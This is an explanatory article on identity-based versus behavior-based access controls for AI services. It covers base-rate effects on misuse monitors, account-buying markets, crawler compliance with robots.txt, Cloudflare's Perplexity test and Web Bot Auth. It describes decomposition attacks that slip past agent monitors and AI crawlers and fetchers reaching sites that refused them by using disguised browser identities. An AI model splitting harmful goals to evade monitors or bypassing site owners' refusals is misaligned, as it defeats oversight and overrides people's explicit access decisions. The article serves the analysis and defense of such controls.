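# Identity-based and behavior-based controls in AI safety

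## The two kinds of control and how their errors are measured

Companies that offer artificial intelligence (AI) models over the internet restrict who may use them and for what. An identity-based control allows or blocks a party (a person, company or piece of software) based on who or what it says or proves it is, usually by checking a list. A behavior-based control allows or blocks a party based on what the operator observes it doing, whoever it is. A service can apply both kinds of control to the same request.

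Suppose a man opens an account with an AI service, describes himself as a security consultant, and a day later asks the model to find a weakness in a hospital's login page and write a program that exploits it. An identity-based control would depend on facts about him, such as the name and profession on the account, the country he connects from, whether a passport or company register confirms what he wrote, and whether his firm is on a list of approved testers. A behavior-based control would depend on the request and its context, such as the wording, the requests that came before it, how many arrive in an hour, and where the finished program sends its traffic. Hospitals pay consultants for exactly this work and criminals ask for it in much the same words, and either control can mistake one for the other.

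### What an identity proves

A declared identity is what a party says about itself without proof, such as "security consultant" typed into a form, or the name a web crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) gives when it requests a page. A party can change its declared identity freely. A verified identity is a declared identity backed by evidence, such as a government document or a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Banks and other providers establish who their customers are through "know your customer" (KYC) checks.

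Verification makes a false claim harder to make, because a liar has to forge, buy or steal the evidence, but it reveals very little about intent. For example, an Extended Validation certificate identifies the legal entity that controls a website. Before issuing one, a certification authority must confirm that the applicant legally exists, has a physical address, does business, controls the domain and has authorized the people who sign. Even so, the CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4* (2026) state that such certificates "focus only on the identity of the Subject" and disclaim any assurance that the named company is honest, obeys the law or is safe to deal with. Similarly, an AI service that has checked the consultant's passport knows whom to hold responsible and whom to refuse next time, but it still has to guess what he will do with the program.

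An identity check at login also lets in outsiders who have stolen a legitimate user's password and insiders who abuse privileges they really hold. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) lists both among the targets of intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that searches system records for signs of attack.

Behavior is closer to the harm than identity is, but an operator sees only some of it, often in pieces. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 configurations of monitors, which are separate systems that read an AI agent's conversations and flag harmful ones. One of the two threats it covered was the decomposition attack, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. The monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at telling harmful conversations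 from harmless ones. But all the monitors did poorly at flagging harmful conversations in the useful period after the agent's first harmful step and before it had carried out the attacker's goal.

### Lists and the party nobody has listed

An allowlist admits only the parties it names, while a blocklist admits everyone except the parties it names. The choice matters most for a party that nobody has listed, such as a company founded last week or a crawler that started running this morning, because only a blocklist would let it in.

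Saltzer and Schroeder made the classic case for the allowlist in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), calling the principle "fail-safe defaults". They argued that omissions from an allowlist are easier to notice than omissions from a blocklist. A legitimate user left off an allowlist cannot get in, and the operator soon hears about it, whereas an attacker left off a blocklist gets in, possibly without anyone noticing.

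That reasoning works well inside an organization, where people who need a file will complain until they get it. It is weaker for a public service, because a stranger whom the service refuses may go to a competitor, and the error leaves no trace either.

Both kinds of list also depend on how reliable the identities are. If the service accepts whatever name a party declares, a party can get past a blocklist by giving an unlisted name and past an allowlist by giving an approved party's name.

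### False positives, false negatives and rare attackers

A false positive is a legitimate party or request that a control blocks or flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example, a stricter detector misses fewer attackers but blocks or flags more innocent people.

How good a given trade is depends on the base rate, the share of all parties or requests that are in fact harmful. The figure an operator usually wants is precision, the share of flagged parties or requests that are in fact harmful. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate (the share of harmful accounts that the detector flags) and f for the false positive rate (the share of innocent accounts that it flags). Then

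precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of all accounts that the detector flags correctly, and the denominator is the share that it flags, correctly or not. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, uses the same formula.

When attackers are rare, even a detector with low error rates can have low precision. Consider a hypothetical service with 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 malicious accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so its precision is 95 out of 1,095, or about 9%. A provider that banned every flagged account would ban more than ten innocent customers for each attacker.

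Catching more attackers barely raises precision. A detector that found all 100 would still have a precision of about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01%, while still detecting 95% of attackers, would raise precision to about 49%.

The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to leave the base rate out of such judgments, and Axelsson's paper is the standard account of how it affects security systems. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, grouped into 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that never missed an intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the security officer would face 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%. Studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested to Axelsson that most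 people stop trusting an alarm well before precision falls that low, when about half of its warnings are false. He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize attacks.

Axelsson acknowledged that his attack rates were assumptions, but detectors built for AI agents can also raise more false alarms than true ones when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines programs meant to detect when an attacker has taken over an agent built on a large language model. One detector scored 0.879 on AUROC, a standard measure of how reliably a detector ranks attacks above harmless runs (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When attacks made up 2% of runs and the alarm threshold was set to catch about 80% of them, the detector's precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts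 for every true one. With attacks at 0.1% of runs, the calculated precision fell to 0.004.

Published test scores can hide this, because test sets contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Pramod and colleagues therefore didn't use the F1 score, a common summary measure that changes with the share of harmful cases. They instead reported how much a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless conversations. This compares monitors more fairly, but 10% is a loose limit for a large service. In the invented example above, a 10% false positive rate would flag about 100,000 innocent accounts.

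Whether a precision of 9% is tolerable depends on what happens to flagged accounts. If a human reviews them, finding 95 attackers may be worth paying for 1,095 reviews. If the accounts are closed, 1,000 innocent customers lose their service. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues more generally that acceptable precision depends on the cost of intervening and the harm prevented. It adds that operators rarely know their base rate precisely, so they should report precision across a plausible range of base rates. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is costly for a security team, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies for how long to wait before responding.

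*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests another remedy, which is to check only high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of the cases checked. Suppose that only 10,000 of the million accounts ever ask for attack code, and that all 100 malicious accounts are among them. Running the same detector on only those 10,000 would flag 95 attackers and about 10 innocent customers, a precision of about 90%.

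Real gains would probably be smaller, because innocent people who ask for attack code look more like attackers than the average customer does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, a detector's precision at a 2% attack rate was 0.117 when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 0.039 when all were "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks.

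### Identity checks make the same two errors

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" come from detection, but they apply equally well to identity checks. A false negative is an impostor who passes the check, and a false positive is an honest applicant who fails it for lack of acceptable proof. Examples of false positives include a consultant whose passport has expired, a researcher with no employer to vouch for her, and a firm in a country whose company register the provider cannot read.

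Some impostors get past identity checks by buying accounts for which somebody else has already passed the check. In its *SecuritySnack* on account sellers, the security company DomainTools describes a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts that marks some of its stock as real-name verified, which implies that those accounts have already passed China's national identity check. Another shop offers Google advertising accounts with elevated trust for between £5 and €300.

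Honest people who stay away are harder to count. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) retell a newspaper report about an online support group of about 400 members for parents of premature babies. After a hoaxer deceived the group for months, members agreed to supply information so that a coordinator could confirm they were such parents. The suspicious atmosphere put some newcomers off. They had not failed any check, so a count of rejected applicants would miss them.

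Base rates matter for identity checks too. If a check wrongly turned away 1% of honest applicants in the invented service, it would exclude about 10,000 people to keep out at most 100 dishonest ones.

Providers publish little that would let an outsider calculate either error rate. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that in the second half of 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. Dividing 1,700 by 1.45 million does not give the share of wrongful bans, since most banned users did not appeal. They may have been guilty, thought an appeal not worth the trouble or already opened another account. The total also combines the two kinds of control, because Anthropic bans accounts both for what their users do and under its policy on which regions it serves.

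### What it costs to replace a banned identity

A ban removes an account, but the person behind it can open another. The ban's effect therefore depends on how difficult or expensive it is to get a new identity.

*The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, gave its name to the forging of many identities by one party. It examines how many identities an attacker can forge in a peer-to-peer network, where many computers share work without a central operator. Suppose the network tries to tell its members apart by making each one do some work, such as solving a computational puzzle. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest acceptable member can then pass as ten members. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can pass as any number of members by reusing the same machine for each test. Customers of an online service also sign up one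 after another, so a sign-up test that demands only effort has the same weakness.

Douceur concluded that, without unrealistic assumptions about the attacker's resources, a large network can rule out such attacks only if a trusted authority certifies identities. The authority may not be obvious. A network that recognizes members by their internet addresses relies on the bodies that hand out addresses. A service that asks for a phone number relies on phone companies, and its accounts are only as scarce as phone numbers.

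Friedman and Resnick studied how a community is affected when its members can easily replace their identities. In their model, players meet at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and everyone can see each name's history. Permanent names sustain cooperation because players punish a name that has cheated, but if players can change names freely, a cheat can return in the next round as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick proved that, if players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better than one in which established players treat newcomers badly until they have paid their "dues". Honest newcomers are treated as badly as returning cheats. An AI service does something similar when it gives new accounts low usage limits.

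For an attacker who works for money, the decision comes down to an inequality. Abuse pays as long as

value per request × requests made before a ban > cost of a new account

In an invented example, each request is worth $0.02 to an attacker, an account lasts 1,000 requests before the provider bans it, and a new account costs $5. Each account brings in $20, for a profit of $15, so the attacker keeps buying them. A stricter identity check raises the price of an account, and better detection gets it banned after fewer requests.

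| Change (invented figures) | Cost of account | Requests before ban | Value obtained | Profit per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | 1,000 | $20 | $15 |
| Stricter identity check | $10 | 1,000 | $20 | $10 |
| Faster detection | $5 | 400 | $8 | $3 |
| Both | $10 | 400 | $8 | −$2 |

In this example, only the two improvements together stop the abuse. Each makes the other more effective. At $0.02 a request, every extra dollar on the price of an account gives the detector another 50 requests to classify it. A provider that can wait for more evidence can also set a higher threshold for bans, so it bans fewer innocent customers.

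Real prices can be far below $5 where the only check is a code sent by text message. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes a project that tracks the market in fake phone verifications for more than 500 social media and commercial platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.26 in the United States, compared with $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and photo-ID rules apply. Not every purchase works. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's codes succeeded 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If accounts cost $0.10 and each request is worth $0.02, a detector would have to ban the attacker by the fifth request to take away the profit, or by about the 246th at the Japanese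 price.

A successful identity check lowers the detector's precision even as it makes the service safer. If the check cut the number of malicious accounts in the earlier example from 100 to 20, the detector would catch 19 of them and still flag about 1,000 innocent customers, so its precision would fall from about 9% to about 2%.

Raising the price of an account also has limits, as Friedman and Resnick explain in discussing entry fees. Because people differ in wealth, a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat keeps out poor honest users, and the best available compromise will often exclude some of them and still fail to deter the richest cheats. Friedman and Resnick's alternative is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary checks who a person is and certifies one pseudonym for that person in each community, using a cryptographic method that keeps the intermediary from learning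 which pseudonym it has signed. A banned person could not then get a second pseudonym in that community, and no one there would learn the person's name. The scheme does not stop people from selling their identifiers, and the trade in verified accounts suggests that some would.

The inequality also assumes that the attacker needs many answers from each account. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to compare the cost of getting around a mechanism with a potential attacker's resources, and some attackers have large budgets or need very little from each account. If a single answer is worth $10,000 to an attacker, paying $5 or even $500 for an account is worthwhile, and a ban after the first request comes too late.

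## Crawler names in robots.txt and the Perplexity test

Since 1994, website owners have been able to ask crawlers to stay away by listing their names in a text file called robots.txt. The file relies entirely on the identity a crawler declares. Under the standard that defines it, *RFC 9309* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, a crawler downloads the file from the top level of a site, finds the rules for its name and follows them. The same name should appear in the crawler's user agent, the text a browser or crawler sends to identify itself when it requests a page.

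A short file might read:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first two lines are a request for GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay off the whole site. The last two apply to every crawler the file does not name and disallow only the drafts folder. The file therefore works as a blocklist. An owner could turn it into an allowlist by changing the last line to "Disallow: /" and adding separate rules for permitted crawlers.

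A crawler's operator decides whether it obeys robots.txt, and a server with no other protection will send the page either way. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and tell owners who need to control access to use a security measure such as a login. They also warn that naming a private folder in robots.txt makes its location public.

### How many crawlers there are to name

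Large AI companies now use differently named crawlers for different jobs. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot to build its search index and ChatGPT-User to open a page when a user's question requires it. A site can therefore refuse to supply training data and still appear in ChatGPT's search results.

Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and filters traffic for more than a fifth of all web domains, keeps a public directory of AI bots. According to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler List Q3 2026* (2026), the directory held 95 bots on October 1, 2026, up from 87 in August. Of those, 67 send a name that a site can recognize. The other 28 send no distinguishing user agent, so a site can't single them out in robots.txt.

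The true total is higher, because the directory covers only bots whose operators have confirmed their identity to Cloudflare. It leaves out Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, which made 4.73% of AI-bot requests in the four weeks to August 3. Lists of well-known bots also cover less of the traffic than they used to. Bots outside the nine busiest made 2.34% of AI-bot requests in the third quarter of 2025 and 12.28% a year later.

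Whether site owners name AI crawlers in robots.txt depends on what they have to protect. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) checked the robots.txt files of about 3,200 reputable news sites against a list of 63 AI user agents. The files named 15.5 of them on average, and 60% fully blocked at least one. Software startups mostly want to be found. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) examined the files of 569 startup sites in October 2026 and found that 82% named no AI crawler.

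### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Perplexity runs an "answer engine", which reads web pages and writes an answer to the user's question. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler to get into sites that had refused it. Corral, Singhal and two colleagues at Cloudflare presented the evidence in a blog post, *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*.

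The investigation began with complaints from customers. They had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and set firewall rules against its two declared crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User, but Perplexity could still access their content. Cloudflare confirmed that the firewall was blocking both crawlers on the pages in question.

Perplexity might have found the same text in a search index or on another site, so Cloudflare built a test that made this unlikely. It bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and nobody could have discovered by browsing. It gave each one a robots.txt file disallowing all bots and a firewall rule blocking Perplexity's two declared crawlers. Cloudflare staff then asked Perplexity about the domains, and Perplexity returned detailed information about their contents.

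Cloudflare also watched the traffic. After a site blocked the declared crawler, requests arrived with the user agent of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. They came from internet addresses outside the range that Perplexity publishes, and the addresses and the networks behind them kept changing. Across tens of thousands of domains, Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from the declared crawler and 3 to 6 million from the undeclared one. The undeclared share of the total was therefore between

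3 / (3 + 25) ≈ 11% and 6 / (6 + 20) ≈ 23%.

Cloudflare could not block this traffic by its user agent without also blocking real people using Chrome. Corral and colleagues write that they identified the crawler through machine learning and "network signals", but give no further detail. Cloudflare's detection system scored all of the undeclared traffic as automated, and the crawler failed the challenges (short tests that a suspicious visitor must pass before a page loads). This behavior-based control blocked the disguised crawler, which a list of names could not stop, and Perplexity's answers then drew on other websites and lost the specifics.

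ChatGPT behaved differently in the same test. Its fetcher read robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the rule against crawling from the file and served a block page instead, the fetcher stopped again, and no other crawler took over.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised crawler for any customer who had turned on its rule for blocking AI crawlers, including those on free plans. Cloudflare sells bot management, so it had a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt is not enough. According to PC Gamer, Perplexity suggested that Cloudflare had used the name of one of its own customers to get publicity.

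Perplexity's main defense was that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes Perplexity's claim that the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only for specialized tasks, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. On those figures, the undeclared share would be about 0.2%.

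Outsiders cannot settle the dispute over volume, because Cloudflare has not explained in enough detail how it attributed the traffic. The test on the new domains does not depend on that attribution. Perplexity had content from sites that had refused it access both in robots.txt and at the firewall, and fetching a page through a browser rented from another company gets around the owner's refusal just as well as disguising one's own browser.

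Perplexity also argued that its assistant is not really a crawler, because it opens a page in response to a user's request, much as the user might. iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* quotes Perplexity's view that a company that can't tell a helpful assistant from a malicious scraper should not decide which traffic is legitimate.

Other companies have since moved toward that position. ChatGPT followed robots.txt in the Cloudflare test, but in December 2025 OpenAI removed the wording in its documentation that committed ChatGPT-User to doing so, according to PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing trade publication. The documentation now warns that the rules may not apply because a user initiates the visit. Google's documentation for its own user-triggered fetchers is similar, while Anthropic still states that all three of its bots respect robots.txt.

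### How often crawlers obey

Cloudflare tested two companies. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), a study from Duke University, analyzed 130 bots that declared a name, using 3.9 million requests made to 36 of the university's websites over 40 days.

Researchers tested how bots respond to rules by changing the robots.txt file on one busy site and leaving each version up for two weeks. The original file barred only a few minor pages. The first new version specified a 30-second wait between pages, the second allowed access to only one folder, and the third disallowed the whole site. Eight bots, most of them from search engines such as Google and Bing, were exempt from the second and third versions.

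Each score runs from 0 to 1. The score for the waiting rule is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds, and the score for the single-folder rule is the share of requests that the rule allowed. The full ban allowed bots to fetch only robots.txt, so a score of 1 means that a bot fetched nothing else.

| Category of bot | Wait 30 seconds | One folder only | Stay out | Average |
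|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search optimization crawlers | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| AI assistants | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| AI search crawlers | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| AI data scrapers | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Fetchers (e.g. for link previews) | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Search engine crawlers | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Intelligence gatherers | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
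| Other | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Headless browsers | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| All categories | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. The average compliance rates fit that conclusion, but the rule to wait 30 seconds between requests was easy to follow because many bots already did so before it was introduced. AI assistants and AI data scrapers also obeyed the stricter full ban much better than the single-folder rule.

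The busiest bots count most toward each category's score, so the categories hide large differences between bots. The row for AI assistants is identical to the scores of one bot, ChatGPT-User. The 0.35 for AI search crawlers under the full ban combines scores of 1.00 for Amazon's crawler, 0.20 for PerplexityBot and 0.04 for Apple's crawler.

An earlier, much smaller study by Liu and colleagues in 2024 was more encouraging. According to Kim and colleagues, seven AI bots visited the test site. Six had promised to respect robots.txt and did. The seventh, Bytespider, had made no such promise and ignored the file.

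The two studies agree more than their headlines suggest. The Duke group also published individual scores for seven AI bots, though not necessarily the same seven. Under the full ban, ChatGPT-User, GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Amazonbot all scored 1.00, and Bytespider scored 0.03. Much of the bad behavior in the Duke data came from general-purpose programming tools and headless browsers (browsers without a visible window, which scrapers often use), and a study limited to well-known AI crawlers would miss both. Apple's crawler is harder to reconcile with the earlier result, since Apple promises to respect robots.txt.

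Some bots broke the rules without reading them. Under each of the two strictest versions, 15 of 47 bots never downloaded robots.txt. Under the standard, crawlers should not rely on a copy more than 24 hours old, but fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file at least once every week. After an owner adds a new name to the list, it may be some time before the crawler's operator could know about it.

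### Impostors

Scrapers have a reason to borrow a trusted name such as "Googlebot", because many sites give Google's crawler access that they deny to others.

Impostors also make the real crawler look worse than it is. Suppose a crawler obeys every rule and sends 95 requests, while an impostor sends 5 forbidden requests under the same name. A log sorted by name would show 95% compliance. More generally, if impostors who ignore the rules send a share s of the requests under a name, then

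measured compliance = (1 − s) × true compliance.

Kim and colleagues looked for impostors by checking which networks the requests under each bot's name came from. If at least 90% of a bot's traffic came from one network, they treated the rest as suspicious. They found possible impostors of 18 bots, but most of these bots had few suspicious requests. Suspicious requests made up 381 of 15,132 (2.5%) for the crawler of Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and 33 of 9,103 (0.4%) for Googlebot.

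At those rates, impostors could lower a score by at most two or three hundredths, which is too little to explain why Googlebot kept to the 30-second wait only 65% of the time. However, the university's security tools filter out some impostors before they reach the logs, so a site without such tools may see more of them.

### Measurements from 2026

The most widely reported compliance figures now come from TollBit, which sells content licensing and bot monitoring and so, like Cloudflare, benefits from reports that bots ignore robots.txt. TollBit found that 30% of AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 violated robots.txt, according to Digiday. For the first half of 2026, PPC Land reports that about 15% of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified reached pages that European sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User was one of three fetchers that reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European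 sites that had named them in robots.txt.

These two percentages do not show an improvement, since the second covers only Europe and only bots that open pages for a user. TollBit also counts every request to a disallowed page as a bypass, even if the operator has said that its fetcher does not follow robots.txt. A bot also has fewer opportunities to break the rules when few sites disallow it, and only 9% of the European sites disallowed Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America.

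Server logs cannot reveal a crawler that poses as a browser. To identify such crawlers, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, set up 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave each visiting program slightly different facts. One might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later they asked chatbots about Alice. A chatbot that answered "Los Angeles" must have got its information, directly or indirectly, from the second visitor.

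The method worked for 18 chatbots. Six of them, including xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen, repeated facts that the sites had given only to visitors with ordinary browser names. Moonshot AI's Kimi appeared to rotate through a long list of such names. Perplexity was not among the six, but the sites had not blocked its declared crawlers at a firewall, so this did not repeat Cloudflare's test.

Ten of the 18 chatbots repeated facts collected by the crawlers of Google, Bing or the Brave search engine. Many of these chatbots were made by companies with no connection to the search engine's operator. A site's content can therefore reach such chatbots through a search index even if the owner blocks every AI crawler by name, and the only sure way to prevent this is to remove the site from the index.

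Seiden and colleagues then took half of the sites offline and told all bots to stay away from the other half. Twelve chatbots kept returning content from both groups. The chatbots or a search engine could have stored the pages earlier, so this does not prove that the chatbots broke the new rule, but it does mean that a rule added after the first visit may change little.

### Whom bot detection wrongly blocks

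Because robots.txt is voluntary, many sites also block bots at the network level, usually through a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai. These services can check a visitor's declared name, internet address, technical traits of its software and behavior over time. In principle this catches disguised crawlers, but it can also block visitors the owner would have welcomed.

In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray repeatedly requested pages from 4,705 popular sites, changing only the name in the user agent (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). Between 18% and 28% of sites, depending on the AI crawler named, refused a request that they granted to Chrome. Only 0.5% refused Firefox, and 5.7% refused an unknown research bot.

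Much of this blocking still depends on the name a crawler declares. When the same program identified itself as Chrome, 61% of the refusals disappeared. A crawler that gives its real name therefore loses access that it would keep by using a browser's name.

Many of the refusals may still have been correct, because the researchers were using AI companies' names from addresses that did not belong to those companies. When they had Anthropic's real fetcher request 180 pages that their imitation had been denied, it received 77% of them. The burden of such checks falls on honest operators who cannot prove who they are, such as academics and small developers who have no published address range and cannot sign their requests cryptographically.

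Akamai and Cloudflare seem to make different errors. Sites behind Akamai refused the unknown bot 32% of the time and ChatGPT-User 45% of the time, which suggests that Akamai tends to block automated software of any kind. Sites behind Cloudflare refused the same bots 0.9% and 27% of the time, which suggests that Cloudflare blocks from a list of AI names. Akamai's approach turns away many harmless unknown bots, while Cloudflare's lets in nearly any bot with an unfamiliar name.

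About a tenth of sites refused any program that was not a full browser, even one that called itself Chrome. These sites could also refuse a script that saves pages for an archive or a research project. Chen and colleagues did not test human visitors or accessibility software, so their figures do not measure how often detection hinders people.

Some of these refusals may surprise the site's owner. In 88% of cases where a site refused a fetcher that opens pages for users, its robots.txt had not disallowed that fetcher. The owner may have chosen to block it with a firewall rule instead, or may have accepted a default setting without thinking about it. Only a refusal caused by a default setting could be a false positive, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies.

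Perplexity's complaint about Cloudflare was partly about false positives. Montti, in *Search Engine Journal*, thought Perplexity made a strong case that Cloudflare was blocking legitimate traffic. Whether he is right depends on whose wishes define "legitimate". The person who asked Perplexity a question wanted it to read the page, but the customers who complained to Cloudflare had explicitly refused to allow that.

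Cloudflare's post gives no false positive rate for its detector, so the share of real people it challenges is unknown. At the end of 2025, TollBit counted one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits. At that rate, a site with 1,000,000 human visits a month would also get about 32,000 from AI bots. If a hypothetical detector caught 95% of the bot visits and wrongly flagged 1% of the human visits, it would flag about 30,600 bot visits and 10,000 human ones. Its precision would be about 75%, compared with 9% in the earlier example of malicious accounts, because bots are much more common than malicious customers. But the 10,000 human visits would still be interrupted by a test, or lost if the site blocks without offering one.

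Archives also lose out when sites use robots.txt to block AI crawlers. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for sites to set terms and charge for access, cites a warning that robots.txt cannot distinguish a commercial training crawler from one that serves an archive or researchers. Publishers trying to block commercial training crawlers often block the others too. For example, Common Crawl publishes an open collection of web pages that AI companies use for training. A site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler to keep out those companies also removes itself from the collection for everyone else.

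Small sites have the fewest options. Keeping a list of crawler names up to date takes time, and many of these sites have no control other than robots.txt. Cloudflare's free rule saves them the work, but they have to accept Cloudflare's judgment about which bots belong together. PPC Land reports that under a policy announced for September 15, 2026, customers who block training crawlers also block Googlebot, because Cloudflare classes it as collecting pages for both search and training. Existing customers could opt out beforehand. A small site that missed the notice could disappear from Google's results while trying to keep its pages out of a training set.

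## Signed requests and AI agents that act as a user's browser

Anyone can copy a bot's name, and checking its internet address works poorly when the operator rents servers shared with many other customers. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an operator sign each request cryptographically, so that a website can verify who sent it. It helps only with operators that want sites to recognize them, and Perplexity, which Amazon took to court over its shopping agent, did not want this.

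### How Web Bot Auth works

The scheme uses a pair of linked keys. The operator signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The current draft, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The process has four steps:

1. The operator publishes its public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
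2. For each request, the agent signs certain parts with the private key. It then adds three headers (labeled lines at the top of the request). One lists the signed parts, one contains the signature and one, called Signature-Agent, tells the site where to find the key directory.
3. The site looks up the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site applies its policy for that operator, such as letting the agent in, slowing it down or refusing it.

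A simplified request might read:

```
GET /kettles
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: "agent.example"
Signature-Input: ("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1790000000; expires=1790000060
Signature: (the signature itself)
```

Here "@authority" stands for the shop's domain name. Because the signature covers it, a dishonest shop could not reuse the signature to impersonate the agent at another shop. The two long numbers are times in seconds that make the signature expire after a minute. Cloudflare recommends roughly that period, according to *web-bot-auth*, an online guide to the protocol. A signature can also carry a one-time number to prevent reuse, but Cloudflare does not check it, so a copied request might work again at the same site within that minute.

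A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the operator's private key. That would have been useful in the test by Chen and colleagues, where sites had to tell Anthropic's real fetcher from an imitation. But it doesn't show how the agent will behave, a limit that TinyFish also stresses. A new scraping company could publish a key and start sending validly signed requests the same day.

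A website learns even less from a missing signature, because people's browsers do not normally sign their requests and neither do scrapers that pose as browsers.

Signing can also reduce the number of sites an operator's agent can reach. If bot detectors stop an unsigned agent at 60% of sites, it still reaches the other 40%, so signing increases its access only if more than 40% of sites would admit it when it identifies itself. Better detection of unsigned bots would therefore make operators more willing to sign.

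### Who signs and who checks

Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts in May. A later version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier and Major (2026) of Cloudflare and Google, was still an individual proposal in mid-August 2026. An IETF working group has since replaced it with its own draft, dated September 2026. The group is behind schedule, since it had planned to submit its specifications for approval by April 30, and the details may still change.

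Companies are already signing and checking requests without waiting for the final text, because the general method for signing web requests is an approved standard. Cloudflare checks the signatures in its firewall and bot-management products, and OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025.

A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), would let an operator publish a "card" with its identity, its agent's purpose and the request rate to expect. The card doesn't prove the agent's purpose, but a site can compare the stated rate with the traffic it receives. If an operator states one request a second and sends fifty, the site can block that operator by name.

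### Identifiers for agents and their users

Web Bot Auth identifies the operator, which may run millions of agents for different people. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes a more specific identifier, with a separate ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the ID to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions.

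*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, extends the protocols behind "log in with" buttons so that a user can give an agent a credential that limits what it may do. A shop could verify, for example, that a known customer had authorized the agent to buy a kettle for up to $50. An attacker who took over the agent would have a valid credential but could not exceed its limits.

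One objection to all such schemes is that they could give too much power to whoever keeps the list of trusted agents. Web Bot Auth needs no central list, since each operator publishes its own key. The registry in the companion draft standardizes the fields on the card and does not approve agents. But a small site cannot investigate every company that signs, so it will probably rely on someone else's judgment. Cloudflare is an obvious candidate, as it already checks signatures and keeps a list of verified bots.

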